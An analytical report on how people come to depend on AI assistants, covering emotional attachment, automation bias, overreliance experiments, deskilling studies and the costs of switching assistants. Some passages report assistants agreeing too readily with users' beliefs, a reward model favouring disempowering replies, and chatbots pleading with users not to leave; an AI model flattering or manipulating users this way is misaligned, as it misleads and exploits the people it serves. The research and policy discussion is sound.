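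These findings give some support to the view that adults should be left to choose. Average effects are small, many people stop on their own, and lonely users may get real relief for an evening. But supporters of this view often take continued use of a product as evidence that people benefit from it. That evidence is weaker because people can want a product more while liking it less, and nearly a quarter of participants in the British trial moved in that direction with the model.

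The evidence gives more support to the view that dependence creates duties. Under Goodin's principle, it hardly matters that the bus driver was lonely before he installed the app, because he is now vulnerable to what its developer decides. Even people who reject that principle have a reason to accept a narrower duty, because the developer sets the assistant's warmth, and Kirk and colleagues showed by experiment that warmth increases attachment. This supports Manzini and colleagues' proposal that developers should test for emotional dependence and avoid designing for it. The British trial took four weeks, and a large company could easily run a test of that length before changing the personality of a product that millions of people use.

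Kirk and colleagues point out that developers typically train models on ratings of single interactions, where warmth is most appealing. A developer could therefore make its assistant steadily warmer while sincerely believing that it was giving users what they wanted. The duty of loyalty that some people want developers to owe would require it to check whether users still felt that way a month later. Whether companies also exploit attachment on purpose, for instance by having chatbots plead with users not to leave, is a separate question.

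None of these trials took a companion away from someone who had relied on it for years. The British participants had used the model for only a month and knew when the study would end. If an update changed the personality of a companion that a man had talked to every night since his wife died, he might grieve far more than a rise of 6 points would suggest.

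## Do people stop checking what the assistant tells them?

An accountant may stop checking her assistant's spreadsheets closely after they have been right for six months, even if she feels no fondness for it. If most people do the same, the case for a duty of loyalty is stronger. Psychologists began studying this tendency to stop checking decades before chatbots, mainly in aviation.

### Experiments in simulated cockpits

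Automation complacency is the tendency to watch an automated aid less closely because it usually works. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that it harms performance. In the study, 40 people operated a flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated system monitored for malfunctions, and they had to notice any that it missed. For some participants the system detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low, while for others it switched between a low and a high share every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were much worse at noticing its failures than people with the variable one.

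When monitoring was their only task, participants noticed failures very efficiently, regardless of how the system behaved. They supervised it badly once they had other work to do, and most people who use an assistant also have other work.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether an aid makes people miss things they would otherwise have seen. According to Aviation Today (2000), the results should "set off alarm bells" about cockpit design. In the experiment, which Skitka describes in *Automation*, 80 students completed eight simulated flights with 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half the students had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. It failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions for six others. The researchers had told these students that the aid was fallible and that the gauges were always right.

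Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed an average of 0.18. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although other instruments on the same screen contradicted them. Only one student followed none of the six, and 23% followed them all. Researchers call missing an event an error of omission and following a wrong instruction an error of commission, and the two together make up automation bias.

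These students underestimated the aid's reliability, guessing about 81% when the true figure was 94%. A small-print warning that an assistant can make mistakes may therefore do little good, since people can believe it and still not check the assistant's answers.

The aid also helped the students overall. Those who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. They gained roughly 11 correct responses on the 88 events the aid handled correctly and lost about 6 on the other 12. A company selling such an aid could truthfully say it improved performance, even though it caused mistakes its users would not have made alone.

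Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and argued that complacency and automation bias overlap, and that both depend heavily on where people direct their attention. Both affect experts as well as novices. Practice does not eliminate complacency. Training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, which affects teams as well as individuals.

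### Wrong advice from language models

A cockpit aid issues a short instruction, but a language model gives reasons and answers follow-up questions. These explanations might help people catch its errors, or their fluency might make the errors more convincing.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

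Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and doctors whose recommendations contained errors in three cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, plus or minus about six. If the whole difference came from those three cases, scores on them were about 28 points lower. But no group worked without AI, so the trial cannot show whether the flawed recommendations were worse than no advice. Current assistants are much better than GPT-4o, so wrong advice is rarer, but doctors may be no better at spotting it.

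Doctors can also rely on AI too little. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnoses, although GPT-4 did well by itself. Some of the doctors must have ignored good advice or failed to get it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists using a different kind of AI, the system's advice influenced participants more when they were under time pressure. More experienced participants relied on it less, which protected them from its errors but may also have led them to miss some correct answers.

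People can adjust their trust if they find out when the assistant was wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, gave participants 30 reasoning questions, each with two possible answers. A separate test group got only 47% right. Participants then discussed five of the questions with a language model that argued for the right answer always, half the time or never. When they learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to trust the model that was always right 67% of the time and the one that was always wrong 21%. Without that feedback, the model that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the model that was always right.

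The traveller whose agent booked the more expensive hotel is like the people without feedback, because she never learns about the better one. The experiments are therefore evidence against the claim that users usually notice and reject self-serving advice, which, if true, would most damage the loyalty view. This evidence is indirect because the models were arguing for false answers, not for a partner that paid commission.

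### Recognising overreliance in ordinary use

Older experiments often measure reliance with a quantity called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

Suppose a man thinks his car is worth $8,000, an algorithm estimates $10,000, and he settles on $9,000. He has moved halfway toward the algorithm's estimate, so the weight he gave its advice is 0.5. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites an earlier study of algorithmic advice in which the average weight was about 0.45.

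Ibrahim and colleagues explain why such measures work poorly for language models. A user may ask for help before forming her own answer, and the advice may be spread over twenty messages, some right and some wrong. Many questions also have no agreed correct answer. The researchers suggest recording how much of the assistant's text users keep in their final version, how often they open its sources, and whether they rely on it more when it is right.

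Liu, Zhou and colleagues recorded the clicks, scrolling and typing of 77 people as they worked with a model whose answers contained planted errors (*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, 2026). Participants ranked items for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised a scientific article, and planned a trip to Copenhagen. In the trip task, those who kept more of the errors typically pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. Those who kept fewer pasted one to three times and sometimes edited the result. People who read the task carefully before turning to the model also tended to keep fewer errors.

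Some participants hesitated, questioned the model and then accepted its answer anyway. The researchers had instructed the model to defend its errors, so asking whether it was sure did not help. These findings are correlations. The researchers had also set time limits that made the model's help necessary, so some of the copying may have been a reasonable way to finish in time.

Ibrahim and colleagues also propose judging reliance by its results, so that a person overrelies if she uses the assistant and fails to achieve her goal. This test is practical, but someone who sensibly skipped a laborious check and was unlucky would count as overreliant. Whether she should have checked depends on what she could have known beforehand.

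### When it makes sense not to check

Checking an answer is worthwhile if

chance of error × loss from an error > cost of checking

Suppose a shopkeeper has an assistant place her stock orders, and a wrong order costs her $500. If 1% of orders are wrong, it is worth spending up to $5 to check each one, or ten minutes if she values her time at $30 an hour. If only 0.1% are wrong, a check is worth at most 50 cents, or one minute. A careful five-minute check makes sense in the first case but not in the second. These values are for a check that catches every error; one that catches only half is worth half as much.

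People respond to how much effort checking takes, though not always sensibly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 people who labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favourably. In Skitka's experiment, checking took only a glance, but participants had to steer at the same time.

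A more accurate assistant therefore gives its users good reason to pay less attention. At the 1% rate, 1,000 orders include ten wrong ones. If the shopkeeper checks them all and finds nine of the ten, one gets through. At the 0.1% rate only one order is wrong, but it gets through because she no longer checks. The assistant makes a tenth as many errors, yet she ends up with the same number of bad orders. She is still better off, because she has saved about 83 hours of checking. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that errors also become harder to detect as models improve, because the output is more convincing. A useful check then takes more effort, while its expected benefit falls.

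The shopkeeper's decision is now only as good as her estimate of the error rate. If the developer switches to a cheaper model and the rate goes back up to 1%, her expected loss rises by $4.50 an order. But at one order a week, she will wait nearly two years, on average, for the next mistake, and a single mistake would be weak evidence that the rate had changed. A developer that handles a million such orders a day would see the number of wrong ones rise from 1,000 to 10,000 if it checked. It could also run the same test orders on both models before switching. Outside testers could do this too, but only the developer knows in advance that the model will change.

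This is a problem for the view that competition will protect users. The shopkeeper could move to a rival in an afternoon, but she has no reason to because she cannot see that the service has become worse.

### Personal decisions

The calculation does little to help a woman who asks an assistant whether her husband is manipulating her, because she does not know how often it is wrong about marriages and may never find out whether its answer was correct.

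Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published the largest study of such conversations, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026). It analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. The study defines people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. In the woman's case, the assistant might confirm from her account alone that her husband is manipulative (reality distortion). It might tell her to prioritise protecting herself over talking to him (value judgment distortion). Or it might write an angry message that she sends unchanged (action distortion).

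To protect privacy, Claude models rated the conversations instead of people. They looked for the potential for each distortion, and also for four "amplifying factors", which are not harmful in themselves but might make distortion more likely. Anthropic's summary of the study gives these rates for the severe level:

| Category | What a severe case looks like | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The assistant confirms a delusion or invents information | 1 in 1,300 |
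| Value judgment distortion | The user hands moral judgments over to the assistant as a matter of course | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |
| Vulnerability (amplifying) | The user is in an acute crisis | 1 in 300 |
| Attachment (amplifying) | The user's sense of identity is bound up with the assistant | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance and dependency (amplifying) | The user cannot get through the day without it | 1 in 2,500 |
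| Authority projection (amplifying) | The user submits to the assistant as a master or a god | 1 in 3,900 |

Mild potential for each kind of distortion was far more common, at between 1 in 70 and 1 in 50 conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some distortion, compared with under 1% for software development. Distortion generally became more likely as each amplifying factor became more severe. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at the same rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion.

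The assistant rarely pushed people into this. Users asked what to do or whether they were in the wrong, and usually accepted the answer. Reality distortion most often came from the assistant agreeing too readily with what users already believed, and much less often from it making things up.

In a separate sample of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings fell below average when there were signs that a user had acted against their own values or judgment, for example by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then writing "it wasn't me". But users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them still rated the conversations highly. A developer that trained its assistant only on such ratings would get no warning about the users who were most misled.

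Sharma and colleagues also tested one of the models that Anthropic uses to score replies in training. They gave it 360 invented prompts likely to invite disempowering answers, and had it choose the best of up to 32 replies to each. The replies it chose were disempowering about as often as replies picked without the model. Training it to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies had therefore not been enough to make it choose disempowering ones less often.

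The study measures the potential for harm because a single conversation cannot confirm that harm occurred. A transcript does not include the husband's side, what the woman valued before the conversation, or whether she sent the message. If she later regretted sending it, she probably didn't tell Claude. The researchers found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and of actual action distortion in 0.018%, and they think both figures are probably underestimates. But some of the people they flagged may have been right about their husbands, and deferring to advice can be reasonable.

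The ratings are also rough. More than 95% fell within one level of a human's rating, but there were only four levels, so a case rated "moderate" could easily be mild. Moderate and severe potential became more common in user-rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether Claude had changed, its users had changed, or different users were leaving ratings.

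### What reduces overreliance, and what it costs

Feedback made a large difference in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, but it is often unavailable when people need it. The shopkeeper learns of a wrong order only when the boxes arrive, and a patient may learn of a wrong diagnosis years later. Developers could partly make up for this by publishing error rates for particular kinds of task and announcing when they change. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend something similar, because a score on a technical benchmark means little to most people. A shopkeeper who read that one order in a hundred was now wrong would know that a five-minute check had become worthwhile. This would require almost no effort from users, and the developer would not have to monitor anyone. It would not make everyone vigilant again, since Skitka's students knew that their aid was fallible and followed it anyway.

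Explanations do not reliably reduce overreliance. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which they increased it, and other research in which they reduced it when checking the answer was easy compared with doing the whole task. The tenant with a letter from her landlord would probably find a link to the relevant sentence of her lease more useful than three paragraphs of legal reasoning, because she can read the sentence herself.

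Another method is to have people decide before they see the advice. Someone who has already written down a diagnosis will notice if the assistant's is different. *Trusting the Tool* reports that deciding first reduces overreliance, but Liu and colleagues note that it adds mental effort and can lead people to reject good advice. At least in medicine, AI can still help people who decide first. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 trial in which doctors made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional resources, whether they used it for a first opinion or a second.

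Requiring an extra check on every answer would waste a great deal of time. With an error rate of 0.1%, a check on a $500 order is worth 50 cents, but a check on a $50,000 pension transfer is worth $50. That supports the Stanford proposal that agents should need approval for certain high-stakes actions, though approval protects people only if they read what they are approving. Liu and colleagues would rather have software intervene when someone's behaviour suggests overreliance. This would interrupt fewer people, but the software would have to record users' clicks and keystrokes, and many users would object to that more than to the interruptions.

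Deciding before seeing the assistant's answer also requires the user to have some view of her own. A doctor can give a diagnosis before she sees the assistant's. But the tenant came to the assistant because she could not interpret the letter, and an office worker who has not drafted a letter without help for three years may no longer have much of her own to compare with the assistant's draft.

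## Do people lose the ability to manage without it?

Suppose an office worker could draft a difficult letter in 30 minutes, and an assistant cut that to five, saving her 25 minutes a letter. After three years without practice, she would need 90 minutes to write the same letter alone, so the assistant now saves her 85. Losing it would set her back more than three times as much as before, even though the assistant has not improved.

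Her alternative to the assistant is now worse, which in Emerson's terms gives the developer more power over her. If she values her time at $30 an hour and has no other assistant, the most she would pay for help with a letter has risen from $12.50 to $42.50. The developer did nothing to cause this and may not know about it.

Her younger colleague has used an assistant since his first day and never learned to write such a letter. He is just as dependent as she is, though he has lost no skill. Researchers have studied the failure to learn a skill far more than the loss of an established one, partly because an experimenter can observe a failure to learn within an hour.

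### Fractions with and without GPT-5

Even 15 minutes with an assistant can affect how people perform without it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 Americans recruited online.

In the first experiment, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The assistant already had each problem and its solution, so they could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. The group that had started with the assistant solved 57% of those three, compared with 74% for the control group. They also skipped more, 20% compared with 11%. Pay did not depend on getting answers right, so the researchers took skipping as a sign that people had stopped trying.

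This experiment probably exaggerated the difference. To exclude people who could not do basic fractions, the researchers dropped anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group could pass that test by copying from GPT-5. This rule and an attention check removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only six of the 191 in the AI group, which probably left more people who were weak at fractions in the AI group.

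The second experiment, with 667 people, corrected this by testing everyone on three easy problems before giving anyone AI. The control group also had a sidebar of worked examples, which disappeared at the same point as the AI, in case the change of screen was itself distracting. The gap shrank to six points, with the AI group solving 71% of the test problems and the control group 77%. The AI group skipped 10% of the problems and the control group 7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Skipped problems counted as wrong, so up to half of the six-point gap may come from people skipping problems rather than answering them incorrectly.

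Participants in the AI group also said how they had used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Test problems solved | Test problems skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| Control group, no assistant | 277 | 77% | 7% |

The people who asked for answers account for the whole loss, but this doesn't establish that asking for answers does the damage or that asking for hints is harmless. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so the groups may have differed from the start, even though all four did about equally well on three easy problems beforehand. Those who ignored the assistant had almost the same experience as the control group, yet they solved 89% of the test problems, compared with the control group's 77%. They were probably more motivated, or better at fractions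 in a way that the easy problems could not reveal. Likewise, the people who asked for answers may have been less motivated to begin with.

In the third experiment, 201 people answered reading questions like those in American college entrance tests. One group had GPT-5 for the first five questions, and a control group did not. Both groups then answered three questions without AI. The AI group got 76% of these right and skipped 8%, while the control group got 89% right and skipped 1%. Answers given too fast for the person to have read the passage counted as skipped.

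Liu and colleagues suggest two explanations. Instant answers may change people's sense of how long a problem ought to take, so that ordinary effort starts to feel excessive. People who never struggle through a problem also do not find out that they could have solved it. Neither explanation involves forgetting how to do fractions, and 15 minutes is too short for that. The control group had also just practised on about a dozen problems, so the gap partly reflects the benefit of that practice. The researchers tested people straight away, and they say their experiments cannot show whether the effect would vanish by the next morning or build up over months of daily use.

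### Learning with an assistant

Missing a dozen practice problems matters more to a student meeting fractions for the first time than to an adult who learned them decades ago. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues studied this in mathematics lessons at a large high school in Turkey (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2024). Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms took part in four 90-minute sessions, which covered about 15% of the term's curriculum, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. One group practised with textbooks and notes. Another used GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT with an instruction to act as a tutor, and a third used GPT Tutor, a version with safeguards intended to protect learning.

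*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, a summary of the trial, reports that after the researchers took the programs away, students who had used GPT Base did 17% worse than students who had never had access. The GPT Base students had tried to use the program as a "crutch" during practice. GPT Tutor's safeguards largely prevented the loss. The trial took place in one school and used GPT-4, which made more mistakes than current models. Some students may have learned errors from it. A better model would teach fewer errors, but its answers would also be more tempting to copy.

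Working adults have to learn new things too. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library (collection of ready-made code) for that language. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and half of them had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The average score was 50% for those who had used the assistant and 67% for those who had not (Anthropic, *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills*, 2026). The assistant saved about two minutes on average, which was not statistically significant, because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it.

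How people used the assistant again seemed to matter. The four programmers who had it write everything finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, but scored 39% on the quiz. The seven who asked it only about concepts and wrote the code themselves took 22 minutes and scored 65%, about as well as people with no assistant. But these groups are tiny, and their members chose their own methods. The quiz came immediately after the tasks, so the trial cannot show whether the programmers without AI would still have known more a month later. The study comes from Anthropic, which sells a coding assistant and had no commercial reason to want this result. Anthropic expects larger effects from coding agents, which leave the programmer even less to do than the chat assistant in the trial.

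### Endoscopists who already had the skill

There is much less evidence that people lose a skill they have already mastered. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence of such a loss among clinicians.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined whether doctors found fewer growths without AI after they had started using it. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel. The clinics switched it on or off depending on the date of the procedure. The researchers compared procedures done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth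 that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% of 795 procedures to 22.4% of 648. If AI caused the whole fall, it led doctors working without it to find adenomas in 60 fewer patients out of every 1,000. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

Other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its national bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have been busier, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, who warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

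The procedures done with AI give another reason for doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, also below the 28.4% rate before they had AI, although the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. An aid that helps doctors see more should have raised the rate. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials overstated the benefit of AI because the doctors in those trials had become worse at working without it. That could explain why AI looked helpful in the trials, but not why Polish doctors found adenomas less often with AI than they had without it before. A change in the patients could explain both falls, though the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

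*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a newer study, found no loss of skill. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and measured the share of procedures in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm. For the six experienced doctors the rate barely changed, from 28.3% to 26.7% with AI and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% afterwards, which was no different from the starting rate after adjusting for differences between patients.

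The Norwegian result is less reassuring than it looks. AI did not help the experienced doctors find more, so they were probably not relying on it much, and people are unlikely to lose a skill by using an aid they barely rely on. The less experienced doctors had gained well over a year of practice by the final phase, which could have hidden a loss. Two of them did fewer than 20 colonoscopies in that phase.

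The two studies may also both be right. The Polish doctors were working without AI on some days and with it on others, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once the AI is gone. This would matter for a duty of continuity, because if skills return with practice, a few months' notice before an assistant closes would give its users time to recover them. The younger colleague who never learned to write letters would need longer.

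AI may also help people learn a skill. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, reviewed the records of six endoscopists and found that those who had trained with AI did better in their later colonoscopies than those who had trained without it. Six endoscopists are too few to settle much, but a program that points out a growth shows a beginner what to look for, unlike a program that writes a whole letter for its user.

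### Working life without the assistant

Most of this evidence covers very short periods. The fraction experiments took a quarter of an hour, the programmers' trial took about an hour, and the Polish comparison covered the three months before and after a change. To cover years, researchers have to use records of what people chose to do, which makes it hard to tell what AI caused.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. The site does not enforce any limit on AI. Yao linked its records to the entry lists of two international contests that ban AI and supervise competitors in person. Yao argues that two programmers can submit equally good work on the website even if one has used AI to get more out of practice and the other has used it to avoid practising. The data are consistent with the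 supervised contests admitting the first programmer and screening out the second. But a programmer who uses AI to avoid practice may have been less committed to begin with, and might not have qualified even without AI.

Yao's argument also suggests that skill loss can go unnoticed at work. As long as the office worker has her assistant, her letters are as good as ever, so neither she nor her manager has reason to ask how well she could write without it.

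de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors*, did ask. They surveyed 119 software practitioners in 17 countries and had them imagine arriving at work to find their AI tools unavailable. Forty-five expected to be slower or less efficient, and 35 expected little or no effect. One of the 35 would simply go back to Google and Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. Another 19 described AI as their preferred source of help, and some of them would put off work until it came back. One wrote, "I would wait until the LLM was available again."

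The answers are not entirely consistent. In the ratings, more than half of respondents reported often or very often feeling restless when they could not use AI, but hardly anyone mentioned such feelings when describing a day without it. The sample came mostly from a recruitment website and does not represent the profession. Respondents were also predicting how they would cope, and someone who has not worked without AI for two years may predict badly. Still, most expected inconvenience rather than helplessness. Losing the assistant would slow their week, which is a real problem but a much smaller one than the visually impaired user would face if her navigation app closed.

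Some people use AI even when an experiment forbids it. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35% of those told not to use AI used it anyway, and in the next, about 25% did so despite stricter warnings. They may only have wanted to finish sooner, so this is better evidence of a preference than of lost ability. Such noncompliance also makes skill loss harder to study, since the people who agree to work without AI and then do so may be the ones who need it least.

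### Help that leaves the user something to do

A good teacher gives a student enough help to take the next step and less as the student improves, which educators call scaffolding. GPT Tutor's results suggest that an assistant can do the same. In the other trials, people who asked for hints or concepts did about as well as people with no AI. Anthropic points out that developers already offer learning modes, such as Study Mode in ChatGPT and a similar setting in Claude Code.

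These modes work only if people choose them. In the second fraction experiment, 61% of people with the assistant mainly wanted answers, though they earned nothing extra for being right. Liu and colleagues call measures such as a Socratic assistant, which replies with questions, "band-aids", because people are still tempted to get a quick answer. They would prefer developers to train assistants for people's long-term abilities as well as immediate satisfaction.

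Many users would find that a nuisance. The tenant with a letter from her landlord needs to know by Friday whether she has to move out, and she would be right to resent an assistant that asked what she thought the second paragraph meant. Whether someone wants to learn a task or just get it done depends on the person and the task. The developer usually cannot tell which, but it could ask and remember the answer. A school can decide for its pupils by buying only the version with safeguards, and an employer could do the same for trainees. For adults using an assistant on their own, an optional mode that is easy to find seems about as much as a developer should have to provide. But a developer has little commercial reason to promote a setting that makes customers need its product less.

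### When losing a skill does no harm

Few adults can still work out a square root by hand, and hardly any of them are worse off. People have always let skills go when a tool made them unnecessary, and they spend the time they save on something else. On this view, an office worker who can no longer draft a letter without an AI assistant has lost little.

The argument is sound for calculators. They cost a few dollars, many companies make them, and they almost never get a sum wrong. A manufacturer also can't change how a calculator adds after selling it. Someone who has forgotten long division therefore depends on calculators but not on any one company, so no company gains power over that person.

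The argument is weaker for children. Liu and colleagues accept that people can delegate fractions to a tool, but point out that a child who never understands them will struggle with algebra. The argument also fails when people need the skill to judge what the tool produces. In the programmers' trial, the largest gap in quiz scores was on debugging, or finding out why code does not work. A programmer who cannot debug cannot easily tell whether the assistant's code is faulty, and so has to trust it even when that is least safe.

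As assistants improve, most users could perhaps let their skills go safely if enough independent experts kept theirs. Airline passengers cannot fly the plane or judge whether the pilot is flying it well, but they are safer than they would be in their own cars. They can rely on inspectors, accident investigators and others who understand aircraft and do not work for the airline. Experts who can judge assistants' work have to learn somewhere, though, and junior programmers who delegate everything are not learning the skills they would need to become experts.

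The number of suppliers also matters. If the office worker could get equally good letters from several assistants, no single developer would have much power over her. If only one assistant had information about her firm's clients and how she writes to them, she could neither write the letters herself nor easily get them elsewhere. That assistant's developer could then charge her much closer to the $42.50 she would pay for help with a letter.

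## How hard is it to switch to another assistant?

Suppose the freelance translator would need two hours to teach a rival assistant her clients' preferences, and she values her time at $30 an hour. Her switching cost is then $60. Economic theory suggests that even modest switching costs like this one affect how companies treat their customers.

### How a small cost becomes a higher price

Paul Klemperer set out the standard economic theory of switching in a 1995 overview and developed it with Joseph Farrell in a 2007 survey. Companies compete hard for customers who have not yet chosen, because they can expect to keep the ones they win. Once those customers have settled in, a company can charge them more or spend less on serving them, until leaving becomes worth the trouble. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, applies this theory to assistants,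 where conversation history, saved preferences and uploaded files make leaving harder over time.

Suppose both assistants cost $20 a month, and the translator expects to need one for another year. Moving pays only if it saves her more than $60 over that year, so the most her present developer can add to the price without giving her a reason to leave is

largest extra charge = switching cost ÷ months of expected use = $60 ÷ 12 = $5 a month

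The developer could instead keep the price at $20 and let the service get worse by the same amount, for example by using a cheaper model whose mistakes take up ten more minutes of her time each month. If her switching cost fell by half to $30, the limit would fall to $2.50.

That difference can decide whether the translator leaves when her developer changes its terms. Zou asked American users of assistants to choose between hypothetical plans with different prices and terms, and estimated from their choices how much each term was worth to them. On average, they would pay $2.97 a month to stop the developer from training models on their conversations, $6.46 to avoid sponsored content in answers and $11.20 to keep human reviewers from reading what they wrote. If the translator has average preferences and her developer starts training on her conversations while its rival does not, she would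 stay if switching cost her $60 but leave if it cost $30. Sponsored answers would make her leave in either case. Hypothetical choices are only a rough guide to what people do with real plans, but they suggest that quite small switching costs could matter.

The limit also depends on how far ahead she looks. Spread over three years, $60 is only $1.67 a month, so people who expect to use an assistant for a long time have more reason to switch than they may think. But if she suspects the rival will raise its price once it has learned her clients' preferences, she expects to gain less by switching, and her current developer can charge her more.

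Developers competing for new customers give some of this money back. A developer that expects to collect an extra $60 from the translator could offer her three free months at the start. Over fifteen months, she would pay $25 for each of the other twelve, or $300 in total, the same as if she had paid $20 every month.

The early discount may only partly compensate users. A developer with few serious rivals need not offer the whole $60. People who take the free months and leave gain at the expense of those who stay. And if the developer profits by letting the service decline, it may save only a few cents from the ten minutes the translator loses each month, which leaves little to fund a discount.

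A company that charges everyone the same price has to choose between raising it to make more money from existing customers and keeping it low to attract new ones. While the market is growing quickly, new customers matter more, which also protects existing customers from price increases. This protection will weaken once most people already have an assistant.

### What the user leaves behind

*Which AI assistant?* (Vonk, 2026) lists four ways an assistant learns about its user: memory of earlier conversations, standing instructions that apply to every chat, projects with their own files, and connections to accounts such as email. People who switch may also lose habits, work they share with colleagues, and a companion they are fond of, though they can take some of these things with them.

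| What the user has built up | Can she take it to another assistant? |
|---|---|
| Past conversations | Usually as a file, though only some rivals can import it |
| Memory | As a written list, which the rival may store only in part |
| Standing instructions | Yes, by copying the text, if it fits the rival's limit |
| Projects | She can upload her own files again but has to rebuild the project |
| Connected accounts | No, but she can connect them again |
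| Habits | No, she has to learn new ones |
| Work shared with colleagues | Often only if the colleagues or the employer move too |
| Attachment | No, only a record of the conversations |

Some of these obstacles are trivial. Vonk reports that Perplexity accepts instructions of up to 8,000 characters within a project, while ChatGPT limits standing instructions to 5,000 characters on paid plans and 1,500 on the free one. Someone moving from Perplexity to ChatGPT might therefore have to cut a few paragraphs. Reconnecting an email account takes minutes, though the new assistant may require a paid plan for it.

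Memory is harder to replace because users mostly do not build it on purpose. According to Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory*, a background process that OpenAI calls "dreaming" picks out things to remember from past chats. In OpenAI's own tests, factual recall rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026. Each such improvement makes the assistant more useful to the translator and makes it harder for her to switch, even though she has done nothing.

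In *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, Dorri and Zwick (2025) draw on Emerson's power-dependence theory to argue that a company gains power from remembering more of a relationship than the customer does, even if it never abuses this advantage. People forget most of what they say, while a company can keep a full record, search it, combine its parts and choose which of them to bring up. In one example, a customer disputes a refused loan and the company quotes old conversations for which the customer has no comparable record. The paper offers propositions to test but no data, so it does not establish how often this happens.

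The theory suggests a use for exports besides switching assistants. A customer who had downloaded her conversations could check the company's quotations against them. She would still not have whatever the company had inferred by combining the conversations, and the company would still have its own copy.

### Most people have tried a second assistant

In June 2026, Zou, who works for the company Profound, surveyed 1,999 American adults who use assistants and weighted the answers to represent all such users. ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of them, Gemini for 25% and Claude for 7%. Four in five had tried a second assistant, but only about 43% deliberately split their work, meaning they named different main assistants for at least two of six kinds of task.

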